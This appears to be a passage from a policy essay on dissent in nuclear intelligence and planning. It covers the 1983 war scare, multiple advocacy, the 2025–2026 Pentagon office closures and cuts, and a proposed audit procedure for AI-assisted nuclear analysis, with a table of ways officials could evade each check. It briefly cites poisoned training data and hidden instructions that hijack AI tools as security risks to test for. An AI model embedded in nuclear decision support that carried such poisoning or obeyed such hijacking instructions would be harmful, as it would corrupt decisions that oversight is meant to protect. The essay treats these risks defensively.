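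The Board also thought that analysts who aim for a single strong conclusion tend to underestimate change and assume adversaries think as they do. It did not want bland compromises either. If the evidence could not support a judgment about an adversary's intentions, it wanted analysts to resist the pressure to make one.

A single team can still share a blind spot. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union could fear an American strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. A team that agreed with him might have given genuine Soviet fear a probability close to zero, or left it off the list. Experiments suggest that sincere dissenters make a group less one-sided, so it would make sense to include some in the team that writes the list.

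The Board thought estimates would improve only if policymakers insisted on seeing the risks, and it did not expect reorganisation to solve the problem.

### Multiple advocacy

Comparative risk assessment deals with what an adversary is doing. The American political scientist Alexander George had proposed in 1972 a way to argue about what to do in response. In his "multiple advocacy", advisers who favour different policies debate them in front of the president. George set three conditions:

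- The advisers have roughly equal information, analytical support, influence and skill in argument.
- The president, or someone acting for the president, supervises the debate.
- There is enough time for a real exchange.

He wanted a "custodian", usually the national security adviser, to run the process. The custodian would strengthen the weaker side and bring in missing views, but would not promote a policy of their own.

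McNamara's review of missile defence came fairly close to this when he made the Army and Alain Enthoven write down where they disagreed, although Enthoven worked for McNamara. The Team B debates did not meet the condition of equality, because junior specialists had to argue against prestigious outsiders.

Multiple advocacy is open to several objections. It takes time, and it makes leaks more likely because more people see the options. National security advisers usually have their own policy views, which presidents often want to hear. Advocates tend to speak for departments, so a view that no department holds may never come up. In a debate about nuclear forces, every participant might represent an organisation with a stake in the weapons. Departments can also trade favours beforehand and present the president with a compromise.

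A president who dislikes open argument can hold the real discussion somewhere else. This objection applies to every advisory method, but especially to multiple advocacy, because the president has to supervise the debate.

Language models could make debate between departments more equal by helping a small office prepare a stronger case. But if only one department had a model with access to secret files, that department would have an advantage over the others.

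### Who can see dissent

The Board's report shows how a government can allow dissent and still keep it from the people who need it. In August 1984 the intelligence officer responsible for warning thought the draft estimate was far too categorical. The procedures did not let him comment in the estimate, so he sent its drafter a memorandum. Senior officials told the Board that warning experts struggled to establish their credibility and often lost disputes with regional specialists.

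The warning staff's view had reached President Reagan that June because William Casey, the director of central intelligence, chose to forward it. Someone leaked Casey's memorandum to the *Washington Times* a month later.

In 1988 the agencies accepted, in an annex to a restricted estimate, that the Soviet leaders' concern had been real. The annex was even more restricted than the estimate itself. A more widely read estimate that December repeated the old doubts. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who had been an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe during the 1983 exercise, set out his objections in a letter in January 1989, just before he retired.

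### Who appoints the analysts

Changes in the US government since 2025 show how easily a leader can reshape the offices that might disagree with them. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, which compared American military strength with that of other countries. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, had taken the lead in the project that became RAND's automated war game. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that Hegseth's memo reassigned the staff and cancelled related contracts.

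*Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon said it would rebuild the Office of Net Assessment "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". The Pentagon also cited accountability, efficiency and the need to focus on the most pressing challenges. *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (Lubin, 2025) reports that Senator Charles Grassley thought the office was wasteful and ineffective.

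Critics of the closure replied that the office was cheap and useful. The research institute CNAS (2025) said it had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and praised its "crucial and often contrarian analysis". Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, warned that closing it would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and make miscalculation more likely.

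In October 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. The Department of Defense (2026) still lists the director's post as disestablished in its official record of senior posts and does not mention a restoration. The office may have come back without a director of the same rank.

A defence secretary can reasonably expect an office to study questions that matter to the department, but an office that must align its conclusions with current priorities cannot test those priorities. The Pentagon's statement did not say whether it meant aligning the office's questions or its conclusions. The old office was not fully independent either. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) noted that its influence often depended on the defence secretary's priorities and personal relationship with its director.

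Legal protection helps only up to a point. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He expected to save $300 million a year and said redundant functions were slowing weapons delivery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

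An August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes GAO's audit of the results. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the weapons programs it oversees from 265 to 173. Some remaining staff had to cover kinds of warfare they did not know well. The cuts also removed senior civilians whose rank had put the office on "more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs, which is close to George's condition of equality. The signatories oppose the cuts, but the figures are GAO's. They also complain that the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

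Leaders also choose many of their outside advisers. In June 2026 Hegseth approved new members for the Defense Policy Board, which is meant to give the department's leaders independent advice. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the chair is Robert Lighthizer, a former Trump administration trade official, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). Such advisers can still disagree with the secretary who appointed them, but a secretary is unlikely to pick people who reject the basis of the current strategy.

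The same month, the acting director of national intelligence removed about 50 career and political staff within days, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*. Treverton (2026) had already argued in *The director of national intelligence needs more than political loyalty* that the job requires other qualities. The number of removals does not show why any one person lost their job, and new leaders often reorganise. None of these changes proves that anyone slanted a nuclear study. But analysts who see colleagues leave may soften an unwelcome finding without being told to, and that would be hard to detect.

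GAO's leadership is better protected, since its head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. A government could give the head of a nuclear assessment office similar protection and set the office's minimum staff and budget by law. The office would also need a right to see documents, because the Pentagon withheld the presidential guidance and the war plan from GAO's auditors in 2012.

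### A procedure for AI-assisted analysis

Suppose a defence ministry wants to use language models to compare possible responses to an attack on an ally. It could take seven steps:

1. Before anyone consults a model, the minister writes and signs the political goal, the measure of merit and the value judgments behind any harm figures.
2. Analysts fix the prompts, the options and the number of runs, and give a copy to an office outside their chain of command.
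3. The software records every run automatically, and the outside office keeps the log.
4. Analysts put the same questions to several models.
5. They vary the main assumptions and report where the recommendation changes.
6. Anyone involved can attach a dissent to the document the minister reads.
7. Cleared staff from outside the ministry, or legislators, review the whole file.

Political choices can enter the analysis at four points: the goal, the assumptions, the measure of merit, and selection and presentation. The table shows which of these points each step guards and how a determined leader could get around that step.

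| Step | What it guards | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the goal first | Goal, measure of merit | Write a goal that only the favoured option can meet |
| Fix prompts and options | Assumptions, selection | Try out wordings in private, then register the one that works |
| Keep all runs | Selection | Use a system that keeps no log |
| Use several models | Assumptions absorbed in training | Pick models known to lean the same way |
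| Vary assumptions | Assumptions | Vary only the harmless ones |
| Attach dissent | Presentation | Brief the result aloud, or restrict who can read the dissent |
| Outside review | All four | Withhold the file, or choose the reviewers |

A conventional response can win if the goal is to "restore the ally's territory with the least risk of a nuclear attack on our cities," but not if it is to "find the best limited nuclear response." If the minister has signed the goal, reviewers can quickly see which of these was set.

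Probably the easiest way to evade the process is to test prompts privately until one gives the desired answer, then run it officially, because the official log will still be complete and accurate. Having someone who does not know the minister's preference write half the prompts would help guard against this. If the ministry's wording produces a nuclear recommendation in 50 of 100 runs and the outsider's in 20 of 100, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the minister would know that the answer depends on the wording.

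Analysts will still need to experiment before they settle on their questions, and they should be free to do so as long as the log includes those runs too.

The outside office needs direct access to the log. After the cuts to the Pentagon's test office, its staff went roughly two months without access to a central set of test data that a contractor managed, according to GAO's audit.

Running each of four models 20 times on every combination of two wordings and three sets of assumptions produces 480 answers. A computer can produce them quickly, but few officials will read them all, so reviewers could check the totals and read a random sample.

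For each key assumption, analysts should report the value at which the recommendation changes, as well as their best estimate. Suppose a limited nuclear strike is worth 10 if the enemy backs down and −1,000 if the enemy launches an all-out reply, while a conventional response is worth 0. The strike is better only if the chance *p* of an all-out reply satisfies 10(1 − *p*) > 1,000*p*, so *p* must be below about 1%. If the minister values all-out war at −100 instead, the limit rises to about 9%.

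Suppose the case for a strike holds only if the chance of an all-out reply is below 1%. No model or human expert can show that the chance is 0.5% rather than 2%. A minister who sees the 1% limit will understand that the case depends on a precision nobody has. A briefing that gives only the analysts' best estimate could hide this.

**The reviewers.** Legislators answer to voters rather than to the minister, but they may leak a file or use it to embarrass opponents. They also depend on the ministry for information. In October 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, told its staff to coordinate all official dealings with Congress through one office. Its stated reason was that unauthorised contacts, however well-intentioned, could undermine the department's priorities. The memo exempted the inspector general, who could therefore be a useful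 second route for an analyst whose dissent has gone missing.

A ministry could evade the procedure by having staff rewrite a model's answer as their own work. Most of the steps should therefore apply to important nuclear studies whether or not anyone used AI. Signed statements of goals, varied assumptions and attached dissents would also have improved the analyses of the 1960s.

A leader with legal authority over nuclear weapons can ignore all seven steps. Ignoring them would leave an unsigned page, a gap in the log or a reviewer who never got the file, and others could ask about that later. A procedure will not stop a leader who does not care about those questions, but it might stop an official who only wants an easy justification.

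### The Federation of American Scientists' risk framework

The best-developed proposal for checking AI in American nuclear systems concentrates on technical faults. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy fellow recommends that several defence and nuclear agencies write a common guide for assessing such systems. They would test for three problems:

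- confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content;
- poor interaction between people and AI, including automation bias;
- weak security, such as poisoned training data or hidden instructions that hijack a tool.

Agencies would measure errors on data close to what the system would actually handle, and would try to attack both the system and its operators. They would also test operators under realistic conditions, including when tired, distracted or under pressure, which would give better evidence about automation bias than surveys of the public. It makes sense that the framework would be stricter with warning and decision support than with uses such as modelling how warheads age.

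The framework does not cover who sets the goal, the assumptions or the measure of merit. A system that passed all three tests could still rank limited nuclear options without considering a conventional one, because an official had omitted it from the question. Adding a signed goal and a complete log to the framework would fix much of this problem with little extra effort.

The proposal is also weak on independence, because all the agencies that would write the guide belong to the executive branch. Strategic Command, which wants the tools and would use them, would help carry out the assessments, along with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The fellow also wants that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates decisions about the arsenal. This would bring AI expertise to the council, but not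 an outside view.

The Pentagon has since renamed the digital office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only two officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for military command. The office's head said existing programs would continue "uninterrupted", so AI testing may be unaffected. But outsiders would find it hard to learn who was responsible for a nuclear risk assessment, or whether that person also ran the program under review.

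### When there are only minutes

A ministry could complete all seven steps during a peacetime review, which lasts months. In a crisis lasting days, it could still try a second wording, record a dissent and call someone outside the leader's circle. A missile attack would leave no time for any of this. The Board estimated that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s would usually have had no more than ten minutes to decide after confirming an attack. In that time they would have had to confer, agree and give orders, probably while moving to an underground command post.

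The checks therefore have to come earlier, when planners prepare the options and developers test the software. Planners could attach one page to each option, giving its signed goal, the assumption it depends on most, signs that the assumption has failed, and the strongest dissent. For example, a limited strike meant to persuade enemy leaders to stop depends on the assumption that those leaders can still reach their forces. If earlier attacks have cut their communications, an adviser can tell the president in one sentence that the option may no longer work.

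A panel that reviewed past intelligence failures for Casey in 1983 had similarly recommended that every estimate list future developments that could change its main judgments. The Board quoted this recommendation approvingly and regretted that the 1984 estimates did not identify such developments.

The ministry should freeze its models and prompts before a crisis. If staff can switch models or reword questions while missiles are in the air, nobody will have time to notice how the change affected the answer. When events go beyond anything the developers tested, the software should display a plain warning instead of a probability.

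The 1983 NATO exercise shows why officers need such guidance in advance. When Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe went on higher alert, Perroots recommended that American forces not raise their readiness. The Board thought the American officers had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". They had never received an assessment that included the possibility of genuine Soviet fear, so they did not know that an American alert might look like the start of an attack. Another officer with the same information might have recommended an alert.
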